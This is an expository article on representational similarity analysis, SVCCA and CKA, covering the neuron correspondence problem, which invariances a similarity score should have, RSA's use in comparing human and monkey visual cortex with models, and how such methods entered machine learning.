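# Representational similarity analysis, SVCCA and CKA: comparing what neural networks represent

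## Why is it hard to tell whether two networks represent things alike?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its representation of the input. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) each compare two systems' representations of the same set of inputs and return a score for how alike they are.

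The methods come from different fields. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to help neuroscientists relate brain recordings to computational models. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adapted an older statistical technique to the layers of neural networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) criticised that technique and proposed CKA instead.

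We need such scores because of how neural networks are built. We can't compare two networks number by number, the way we can compare two photographs of the same size pixel by pixel.

### A layer as a table of numbers

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same incoming numbers in parallel, and a hidden layer is one between the input and the output.

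A training algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. The random starting point is called the seed. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture (arrangement of layers) and the same training data.

From here on, a layer's representation means the matrix of its activations on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If the layer has p neurons, this activation matrix has n rows and p columns.

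A layer's responses form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, which can be read in two ways. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, read it by rows. Each input is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the arrangement of the points shows which inputs the system treats as similar. Raghu and colleagues read it by columns, so each neuron is the list of its responses to the whole set of inputs. They point out that a complete description of a neuron would need its response to every possible input, which is impractical, and they were interested in a particular kind of data, such as natural images. A layer's representation therefore depends on the inputs chosen, and a different set may give a different similarity score.

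Most of the methods begin by centering the columns, which means subtracting from each column its own average. Suppose a layer of two ReLU neurons responds to four inputs with (2,2), (2,0), (0,2) and (0,0). Each neuron averages 1, and subtracting that average gives

X = (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1), (−1,−1).

Centering removes each neuron's mean activation and keeps the differences between its responses to different inputs. This loses little, because a change in the next layer's biases can cancel any constant shift.

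### The correspondence problem

Neuron 5 in one network has no particular correspondence to neuron 5 in another, because the order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary. Reordering them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 10 neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, such orderings, and the counts multiply across hidden layers (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). Which ordering a network ends up with depends on the random seed.

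Perhaps, then, one only needs to find the right order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried this on four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The four performed almost equally well, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in one network, the group looked for the neuron in another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly over the validation images. (A correlation of 1 means that two neurons rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation.)

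In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some neurons had no close counterpart. The matches got worse when Li and colleagues required every neuron to have its own partner. They guessed that one network might use six neurons to cover a family of features, such as human faces, where another uses five, leaving one neuron with an almost unrelated partner.

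They also found that groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same directions of activation space even though the individual neurons did not match. The example X shows how this can happen. Rotating its four points by 45 degrees gives responses of roughly (1.41, 0), (0, −1.41), (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0). Every neuron in the old layer has a correlation of 0.71, ignoring the sign, with every neuron in the new one, so a search for matching pairs finds only mediocre matches. Yet the four points still form a square with the same distances between them.

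Raghu and colleagues trained two very small networks from different seeds on a toy problem and plotted the most active neurons of each network's last hidden layer. The two sets of curves looked quite different. But when they combined each network's neurons into suitable weighted sums, the leading curves from the two networks were nearly identical up to a change of sign.

Layers also differ in width. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the first layer has 96 channels (the counterpart of neurons in a layer that scans across an image), the second 256 and the third 384, so the channels of even two neighbouring layers in one network can't all be paired one to one. Comparing a network with a brain is harder still, because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records from voxels, small blocks of tissue that are not the same kind of thing as units in a model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit observe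 that mapping voxels to model units is difficult and generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

RSA compares tables of how differently each network represents pairs of inputs, and CKA compares tables of how similarly each network represents them. The canonical correlation step in SVCCA finds weighted sums of neurons that match across the two networks. None of the three methods has to pair individual neurons.

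### What a score should ignore

A similarity score s takes two activation matrices X and Y, whose rows correspond to the same inputs, and returns one number s(X,Y). A useful score must ignore some differences, including at least the order of the neurons. A score is invariant to a change if making that change to a representation leaves the score the same. Three changes matter for the methods here, and each replaces the neurons with weighted sums of the original ones, using weights from a square matrix (U or A below).

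| Change | In symbols | Effect on the square X | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal transformation | XU, where UᵀU is the identity matrix | rotates or reflects it | all distances between inputs |
| Uniform scaling | αX, where α is a positive number | enlarges or shrinks it | the ratios between distances |
| Invertible linear transformation | XA, where some A⁻¹ undoes A | turns it into any parallelogram | every weighted sum that a next layer could compute |

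Reordering the neurons is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, and orthogonal transformations and uniform scalings are special cases of invertible linear ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a measure can distinguish only representations that its invariances do not make equivalent. A score that ignores more changes can therefore tell fewer representations apart.

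We need to decide which changes a similarity score should ignore. For example, we can build a second network from the same two-neuron layer by multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3, which triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by 3. If a neuron in the next layer gave the two activations weights of 6 and 2 in the first network, it gives them weights of 2 and 2 in the second.

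| Input | Activations, first network | X (centered) | Activations, second network | Y (centered) | Total reaching the next neuron, in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,2) | (1,1) | (6,2) | (3,1) | 16 |
| 2 | (2,0) | (1,−1) | (6,0) | (3,−1) | 12 |
| 3 | (0,2) | (−1,1) | (0,2) | (−3,1) | 4 |
| 4 | (0,0) | (−1,−1) | (0,0) | (−3,−1) | 0 |

Kornblith and colleagues note that multiplying a layer's activations X by an invertible matrix A makes no difference to the rest of the network if the next weights W are replaced by A⁻¹W, because (XA)(A⁻¹W) equals XW. On this reasoning, X and XA are the same representation, and a good similarity score should ignore every invertible linear transformation. Raghu and colleagues took this view.

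X and Y are not alike if we compare the distances between inputs. In X, input 1 is 2 units from both input 2 and input 3. In Y, it is still 2 units from input 2 but 6 from input 3. The inputs form a square in X and a rectangle three times as long as it is wide in Y, and no rotation, reflection or uniform scaling can turn one into the other.

A score that ignores both rotations and the stretching of single neurons also ignores every other invertible linear transformation. This is because any such transformation amounts to a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), followed by a stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation.

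Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore all invertible linear transformations. When a layer has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs, such a transformation can turn its table into that of any other such layer, so a score that ignores these transformations is the same whatever the two layers have learned. They also argue that stretching affects training even when it does not change the finished function. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, at least in the linear case, which can be solved exactly. A next layer trained on Y would therefore learn the first neuron's distinction before the second's, while one trained on X would learn both at the same pace. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,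 developed similar directions of greatest variation. There would be no reason to expect this if the sizes of directions were an accident of the weights. They recommend ignoring only orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling.

This position is reasonable, but it gives up the link to function that made the first argument attractive. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no fixed function such as ReLU between them. In such networks, one can apply any invertible transformation to the hidden layer and cancel it in the next weights. To show how much freedom this leaves, they chose weights that solve the task perfectly and whose hidden responses to a set of items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

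With ReLU, the freedom is smaller but still large. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, list the remaining changes that preserve a network's function, which are rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding new ones whose effects on the output cancel or are zero. After such changes, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. These pairs are constructed, so they do not show that ordinary training produces such pairs, but they do show that a score that depends on distances can indicate a difference when the two functions are identical.

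A measure can also mislead by ignoring too few differences. In many language models, one can rotate the hidden activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, leaving the output unchanged. The permitted rotations depend on the normalization layer, which brings activations to a standard size. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, applied such rotations to five models and then counted the important directions in a layer with a standard procedure that shuffles each column separately and so depends on the choice of axes. In a control where centering was the only preprocessing, the rotations did not change the amount of variation along each of the layer's main directions, but the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

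Even rotation can change what a representation means. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, in which designers have given each axis a meaning such as "bright" against "dark". Rotating these embeddings destroys the meaning of the axes. Similarly, each column of a network's outputs belongs to a fixed class, so a score that ignored the order of the columns would treat a network certain of one class as equivalent to a network certain of another.

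Choosing an invariance therefore means deciding which representations count as the same, and that decision should depend on the purpose of the comparison. X and Y count as the same if we care about what a next layer could compute from them, but not if we care about which inputs lie close together.

### The comparisons people wanted to make

Some researchers wanted to compare the layers of one network to see where the representation changes. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at every stage of training with every layer of the finished network, which shows the order in which the layers approach their final representations.

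Comparing networks trained from different random seeds tests whether training finds the same solution each time. Li and colleagues asked this question because such networks often perform equally well, but equal accuracy doesn't show that they have learned the same features.

Comparing two models is harder because they may differ in width, depth and type. Kornblith and colleagues asked whether the layers of one architecture correspond to those of another, and whether one architecture learns similar representations from different datasets.

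Comparing models with brains is the oldest of these uses. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a recent example, uses RSA to relate the layers of an image network to human fMRI and EEG recordings for 24 object conditions. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey related work that compares humans with other primates, people with one another, and musical expectations across cultures.

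## What is representational similarity analysis, and what did neuroscientists use it for?

Neuroscientists who study how populations of neurons process information work with recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini call relating the three quantitatively a fundamental challenge for their field. The obstacle is the correspondence problem, which arises when comparing a model with a brain, and also when comparing two recording techniques, two people or two species.

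The neurons of two brains can't be matched one to one, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*). Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, compares the fine pattern of activity in a brain region to a fingerprint, which is unique to its owner, and the region itself to a finger, which does the same job in everyone. RSA is an attempt to compare regions across brains while ignoring these individual differences in their fine patterns.

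### Similarity of similarities

Psychologists had faced a version of this problem decades earlier, when they asked how a mental representation can resemble the thing it stands for. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among representations resemble the relations among the things represented. The representation of a lime need not be green or share any other property with a lime, but it should be closer to the representation of a lemon than to that of a ladder, because a lime is more similar to a lemon than to a ladder. They called this second-order isomorphism, an isomorphism being a match that preserves structure.

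Shimon Edelman argued in a 1998 article that "Representation is representation of similarities", as its title puts it. In the same year, he and his colleagues applied the idea to fMRI. They showed people shaded pictures of animals and vehicles, recorded the fMRI patterns, and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that the distances between them approximate the measured dissimilarities. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods in brain imaging, reports that this arrangement agreed closely with the one derived from people's own similarity judgments.

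RSA had precursors in psychology, brain imaging and the study of artificial networks, where Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had correlated the dissimilarities of hidden units in 2000. Many of the early studies used similarity to explore data, whereas Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a general procedure for testing hypotheses, in which brains, models and behaviour are all described by the same kind of table.

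### From responses to a score

The analysis begins with a set of stimuli, such as images, and a pattern of responses to each one. With fMRI, researchers usually fit a statistical model to estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each image. With electrodes, they count each neuron's spikes in a short window after the image appears, and with an artificial network they read off the activations. Each method gives an activation matrix with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel, neuron or unit.

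The researcher then chooses a measure of how different two rows are. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the correlation distance as a popular choice, which is 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns across neurons. Li and colleagues instead correlated neurons across images. The distance is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for exact opposites. Because a correlation is unaffected by the average of each pattern, this distance does not reflect how active the region is overall, which neuroscientists often study separately.

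A simpler measure is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points in activation space. The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a correction for noise. For two patterns a and b, its square is

d² = (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how much each channel's noise varies and how far the channels' noise varies together. A difference in a noisy voxel therefore counts for less than the same difference in a reliable one.

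The choice of distance largely determines which changes to a representation affect RSA. Rotating the square X leaves its Euclidean distances unchanged but can change its correlation distances. After the 45-degree rotation, inputs 1 and 2 have responses (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). In both, the first neuron's response exceeds the second's by the same amount, so the correlation is 1 and the dissimilarity is 0, even though the points lie 2 units apart. Before the rotation, the correlation was undefined because input 1 drove both neurons equally. This is an extreme case because there are only two neurons, but correlation distances also depend on the axes in larger layers.

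The Mahalanobis distance can stay the same even after the stretching that turned X into Y. Suppose both neurons in X carry independent noise of the same size. Tripling the first neuron's activation triples its noise too, so in units of noise the four inputs are as far apart as before. If the noise enters only after the tripling, Y's longer side does make inputs easier to tell apart. Neuroscientists care about distances because they show how easily inputs can be told apart. According to *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, the full distance matrix captures the information available to any linear decoder, meaning any readout that takes a weighted sum of the responses.

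The next step is to enter the dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The table is symmetric, with zeros on its diagonal because a pattern does not differ from itself. For n stimuli, the n(n − 1)/2 values above the diagonal therefore contain all of its information. Because the rows and columns stand for stimuli, two RDMs for the same stimuli can be compared entry by entry even if one comes from 674 neurons and the other from 316 voxels.

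The four-input example has six pairs. With squared Euclidean distances, X and Y give these values:

| Pair of inputs | Squared distance in X | Squared distance in Y | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 36 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 | 40 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 40 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 36 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

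The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns of distances. The Pearson correlation is 0.59. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each value by its rank and gives tied values their average rank, is 0.87, because the two diagonals of the shape are the longest distances in both X and Y. So the choice of correlation alone moves the score between two networks that compute the same function from middling to high. With unsquared distances, Pearson would fall to 0.56 and Spearman would stay at 0.87, because squaring doesn't change the order. Including the zeros on the diagonal of each RDM would be a mistake, because they match in any two RDMs and would raise the Pearson score here to 0.78.

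Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for comparing models with brains. A model might correctly predict which pairs of images evoke the most different neural responses, while the fMRI signal stretches or compresses those differences nonlinearly. This distortion doesn't affect rank correlations as long as it preserves the order of the differences.

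To test whether two RDMs are more correlated than chance would produce, researchers repeatedly shuffle the stimulus labels of one RDM and recompute the correlation. A standard significance test would be misleading because the entries of an RDM are not independent, since each input contributes to several of them (three of the six in our example). Shuffling the labels removes the correspondence between the two systems but preserves the dependence within each RDM.

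Y's four labels can be shuffled into 24 orders. The Pearson correlation is 0.59 for eight of them, 0.41 for another eight, and −0.99 for the rest. A third of the orders match the true labelling's score of 0.59, so that score is not evidence of a relation. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven stimuli, which have 5,040 orders, and their software requires at least 20.

### The same 92 pictures in two species

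The study that made the case for the method compared the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of humans and monkeys, which neuroscientists regard as holding a high-level representation of visual objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 92 colour photographs of isolated objects on a grey background. The objects were human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial inanimate things.

The monkey data came from an earlier experiment led by Roozbeh Kiani. Two monkeys saw the images in rapid succession, each for 105 milliseconds, as part of a set of more than 1,000. Electrodes recorded 674 IT neurons, one cell at a time. Four people then saw the same 92 images in a scanner, each for 300 milliseconds, while they pressed a button to report colour changes in a small cross, a task that drew attention away from the pictures. The researchers kept the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly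 to images in separate scanning runs, so they did not select voxels to fit the monkey data.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the correlation distance to compute one RDM per species, each covering 4,186 pairs, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.49, and none of 10,000 random relabellings produced one as high. In both species, the largest division separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters among the animate ones. These clusters came from an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar patterns without using category labels.

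A shared division into animate and inanimate could have produced the whole correlation by itself. To check, they correlated the dissimilarities within categories.

| Pairs of images | Human–monkey correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
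| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

The match goes beyond the broad categories, although it is much weaker among inanimate objects. The two face results rest on only 12 images each, which the authors note gives the test little power. They also suggest another possible explanation, that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way. Human IT did distinguish human faces more sharply than monkey IT did, but the reverse effect for monkey and ape faces was not significant.

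A correlation of 0.49 means that the dissimilarities in one species linearly account for about a quarter of the variance in the other's. The correlation doesn't show how much of the rest is measurement noise and how much is a real difference between the species. The two species were also recorded with different methods, as the authors acknowledge, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the species or the method. Agreement is easier to interpret because it held despite both changes.

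The category structure was largely missing in early visual cortex, where the brain first processes what the eye sees. Kriegeskorte and colleagues converted the dissimilarities to percentiles and compared pairs that cross the animate–inanimate boundary with pairs that don't. The difference was 36 percentile points in human IT, but between 2 and 7 in early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included. The RDMs of the two regions still correlated at 0.38, so IT appears to retain some of the visual similarity found in early visual cortex and add the categories to it.

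### Which models resemble the cortex?

None of the models that Kriegeskorte and colleagues tried reproduced the category clusters. They tested the raw images, colour histograms, silhouettes, a model of the first visual area, and an intermediate stage of HMAX, a model of object recognition built from layers of feature detectors. They suspected that a model would have to learn from labelled examples which features separate categories. They offered their images and RDMs to anyone who wanted to test a model.

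Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, applied this test to 37 model representations. These included HMAX and other models from neuroscience, hand-designed features from computer vision, and a deep convolutional network, which passes an image through many layers of small learned filters. They compared each model's RDM with those of human and monkey IT, using images that had not been used to train the models.

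Models that categorised objects better also resembled IT more closely, and their patterns clustered more strongly by category. Models trained without labels left most of the clustering in IT unexplained. The deep network, trained on more than a million labelled images, categorised best and came closest to IT, but did not fully account for it. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte could fully account for IT only by reweighting the network's features and adding combinations of them that separate animate from inanimate objects and faces from everything else.

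The reweighting is a linear change, like the one that turned the square X into the rectangle Y. If a score should ignore such changes, the network already contained much of what IT represents, though in the wrong proportions, but if the proportions are part of the representation, then its representation was partly wrong. The added combinations are weaker evidence for the network, because the researchers already knew that IT emphasises those distinctions.

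Encoding models predict each voxel's response separately as a weighted sum of a model's features, and researchers fit the weights on responses to a separate set of images. Basic RSA needs no such fitting, but it doesn't show which voxel responds to what. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) treat the two approaches as complementary.

Researchers still compare brains with networks this way. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* adds timing to the comparison by computing a separate RDM for each moment of the EEG recording. Matching these RDMs to those from fMRI links the time a representation arises to its location in the brain.

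### Behaviour, colours and faces

RSA can bring in behaviour because an RDM can be built from people's ratings of how different two objects are, their reaction times, or how often they confuse two stimuli. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that objects which evoke similar patterns in human IT also tend to look similar to people. IT explained these judgments better than early visual cortex or a range of computational models did. But as Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out, people's judgments also emphasised the divisions between human and nonhuman and between natural and man-made, which stood out less in IT.

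Two of the studies they review show that the geometry of brain responses can reveal more than whether information is present. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger recorded fMRI responses to colours. In the first visual area, V1, the patterns for each colour clustered tightly, so a decoder could tell the colours apart. But the arrangement of the patterns followed the arrangement of colours in human perception only in a later area, V4. The other study recorded from face-selective areas of the macaque brain. At a middle stage, faces pointing in the same direction evoked similar patterns, regardless of identity. At a later stage, different views of the same individual evoked similar patterns. Testing only whether faces can be told apart might give a positive result at both stages and not reveal this change.

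An RDM doesn't show that the brain uses the geometry it describes. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, stress that calling a pattern of activity a representation implies that other neurons use it. Two RDMs can also be similar because both systems respond to an incidental property of the images, such as their outlines.

### Repairing the statistics

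Many later refinements deal with noise, which biases the distances. Suppose two images evoke the same true pattern across 100 voxels, and each measurement adds independent noise with variance 1 to every voxel. The expected squared distance between the measured patterns is then 200, although the true distance is 0. If the noise is equal and independent for all images, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and hardly affects correlations between RDMs. But if some images have noisier measurements than others, or if measurements share noise because the images appeared close together in time, even the order of the distances can change.

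Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher measures each pattern in two separate runs, takes the difference between the two images in each run, multiplies the two differences voxel by voxel, and adds up the products:

d = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂),

where the subscripts mark the run. Noise in one run is independent of noise in the other, so its contribution averages out to zero. When the true distance is zero, about half of the estimates come out negative. Researchers should keep these negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back. The version of this estimate that also corrects for noise covariance goes by the name "crossnobis", from cross-validated Mahalanobis.

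Correlation distance can be large even between two images that evoke no response in a region. Their patterns are pure noise, so the correlation between them is near 0 and their dissimilarity is near 1, as though the region distinguished them clearly.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with noisy data, so Nili and colleagues estimate a noise ceiling, the expected score of the unknown true model. For an upper bound, they average the RDMs of all subjects and correlate that average with each subject's RDM. This overestimates the ceiling because each subject's own noise is part of the average. For a lower bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the average of the other subjects' RDMs. If the best model scores below the ceiling, it misses some structure in the data that a better model could explain. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, researchers need better data to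 find any remaining faults in the model.

The choice of correlation also affects model comparisons. A simple categorical model predicts one dissimilarity for all pairs within a category and another for all pairs across categories, so its RDM has many ties. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two such models scored significantly higher than the true model under Spearman correlation. The researchers recommend Kendall's τ_A, which is the number of pairs of RDM entries that the two RDMs order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the number of all pairs, including ties. X's RDM also has many ties, and its τ_A with Y's is 8/15, or 0.53, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

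A significant correlation with a brain region's RDM is weak evidence for a model. Nili and colleagues observe that many models explain some part of a region's RDM, so finding one that does adds little to understanding. Researchers learn more by comparing several models, and the choice of test determines what the result generalises to. Shuffling stimulus labels tests whether two RDMs are related in the subjects studied. A test across subjects supports a claim about people in general, and the 2014 toolbox requires at least 12 subjects for it. Neither test shows whether the result would hold for a different sample of images, so researchers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the stimuli with replacement and recomputes the result. Later methods resample subjects and stimuli together, since researchers usually want to generalise to both.

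The open-source Python package rsatoolbox implements cross-validated distances, comparisons that handle ties, noise ceilings, and the bootstrap over subjects and stimuli. It also supports models with adjustable parts, such as feature weights, provided that researchers fit those parts on one portion of the data and test them on another. Another option corrects for the noise shared by RDM entries that involve the same stimulus. When the noise is independent and equal across stimuli, the cosine similarity of two RDMs corrected in this way equals linear CKA.

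## How did these methods reach machine learning?

Judging by the papers' reference lists, machine learning took only part of this approach from neuroscience, although RSA came before SVCCA and CKA. Two researchers compared artificial networks using the distances between each network's representations of different inputs a decade before RSA had a name, and the formulas behind SVCCA and CKA come from statistics and kernel methods. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge the clearest debt to neuroscience, which is more for the idea of comparing similarities than for the mathematics.

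### Colour networks and a quarrel about meaning

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the activation space of a neural network captures meaning, because things with similar meanings produce activation patterns that lie close together. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised an objection that, applied to networks, is the correspondence problem. They argued that we can't say your concept and mine occupy the same position unless we know that our two spaces have the same dimensions, and deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

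Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't need to be matched. On their view, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own space. They considered cluster analysis, which groups nearby patterns into a tree, but found no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are. Instead they computed the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation patterns in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. This is the calculation that gave 0.56 for the square X and the rectangle Y with unsquared distances.

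Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on small networks that classified 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each sample consisted of 12 light readings across the visible spectrum. They fed the samples to the networks in different forms, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. One form gave the readings as decimals, another gave each reading as eight binary digits, and a third turned each reading into a bump of activity across five input units. The last form replaced the readings with a three-digit serial number for each sample, which still carried some information because the samples were sorted by colour.

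For each form they trained five networks from different seeds, each with three hidden units. Hidden-layer distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same form of input. Across the three forms based on light readings, the correlations were all above 0.8, and correlations with the serial-number networks were somewhat lower.

Some of this agreement existed before training. The decimal and bump inputs already had almost identical distances, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The serial numbers were a harder test because their distances were almost unrelated to those of the other inputs. In a second experiment with a different training procedure, the correlation between serial-number networks and light-reading networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training but did not test this explanation.

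The result for width is stronger. Networks with between 3 and 10 hidden units, trained on the same form of input, had an average correlation of 0.934. The correlation between hidden layers and inputs was only 0.23 for light readings and 0.33 for serial numbers, so the networks had not just copied their inputs. They may have agreed mostly because they had learned the same five labels, since any network that separates the colours will tend to put two reds closer together than a red and a blue. Laakso and Cottrell did not report correlations within colours, a check that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later made on their human and monkey data.

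A longer article followed in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2000. Its method is basic RSA without the noise treatment, significance tests or brain data, but machine learning researchers were slow to notice it.

### Matching neurons across seeds

Li and colleagues had engineering reasons for asking the question. Large training runs often split the work among several copies of a network, and averaging the copies' weights works poorly once they have diverged. Li and colleagues suggested that matching up the neurons first might help, and that knowing which features networks share could help people combine several networks into one.

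Li and colleagues' one-to-one matching of neurons worked for many neurons in the first layer but much less well in deeper layers. With a match defined as a correlation above 0.5, 17% of the first layer's neurons had no match in the other network. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The use of linear correlation probably doesn't explain the poor matches. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relations, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

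Li and colleagues then allowed one neuron to correspond to several. They trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In the third to fifth layers, the map predicted poorly even without the penalty, for reasons they said they did not fully understand.

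To find many-to-many matches, they clustered neurons from both networks together, using the weights of the map. This produced small groups, such as four neurons from each network that seemed to cover the same four-dimensional space. They concluded that the first two layers represent some features with single neurons and spread others over a few.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, thought this approach too ad hoc and replaced it with a definition. John Hopcroft, a computer scientist at Cornell, is an author of both papers. Take a set of neurons from each network, and treat each neuron as the list z of its responses to the inputs. The two sets match if, for every neuron in either set,

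dist(z, S) ≤ ε‖z‖,

where S contains all the weighted sums of the neurons in the other set, dist is the distance from z to the nearest of those sums, ‖z‖ is the length of z, and ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, the best weighted sum must account for at least 75% of the neuron's squared length.

Individual neurons of the square X match those of its rotated copy only moderately well. But the first neuron of X is exactly a weighted sum of the first and second rotated neurons, with weights of about 0.71 and -0.71, and similar sums recover all the others. So the two layers match completely, even with a tolerance of zero.

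Two matches can always be combined into a larger one, so there is a single largest match. The algorithm for finding it starts with all the neurons in both layers and removes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce. Each removal leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest, so the algorithm keeps checking both layers until there are no more neurons to remove. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain.

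Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using five networks with different seeds in each experiment. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where the layers receive the same data and have few dimensions to differ in. It was also sometimes high near the output, where accurate networks have to produce similar outputs. Even in these layers, hardly any small groups of neurons matched.

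This result is surprising for a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation, but the measure is strict in another way. A neuron that just misses the tolerance counts the same as one that has nothing in common with the other network, and excluding it can cause others to be excluded. Wang and colleagues saw that their result could mean either that networks trained from different seeds learn different representations or that matching sets of neurons is a poor way to measure similarity. Kornblith and colleagues cite this work and SVCCA as having suggested that the intermediate layers of such networks have little similarity, and they present CKA as a better measure.

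### Canonical correlation and the motor cortex

Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate as strongly as possible. Raghu and colleagues say that nobody had previously used it to compare deep representations. They mention two related uses, aligning word embeddings across languages and comparing modelled with measured brain activity.

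The second is a 2015 study by David Sussillo and colleagues in *Nature Neuroscience*. They trained a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back into the network, to produce patterns of muscle activity, and used canonical correlation to compare it with recordings from motor cortex. This was two years before SVCCA was used to compare artificial networks with one another. It is the best evidence that SVCCA owes something to neuroscience, but the evidence is weak. The study is the only neuroscience paper among the SVCCA paper's 21 references, and Raghu and colleagues cite it as a related use, without saying that it gave them the idea. For the method, they cite a 2004 overview of canonical correlation written for machine learning.

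Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, acknowledge their debt to Li and colleagues, whose search for matching neurons they describe as the most recent work on comparing what networks represent. Jason Yosinski worked on both papers. Dropping low-variance directions before looking for correlations also has precedents outside neuroscience. Kornblith and colleagues cite a 2003 report on the geometry of kernel methods and a 2015 paper on matching images with sentences.

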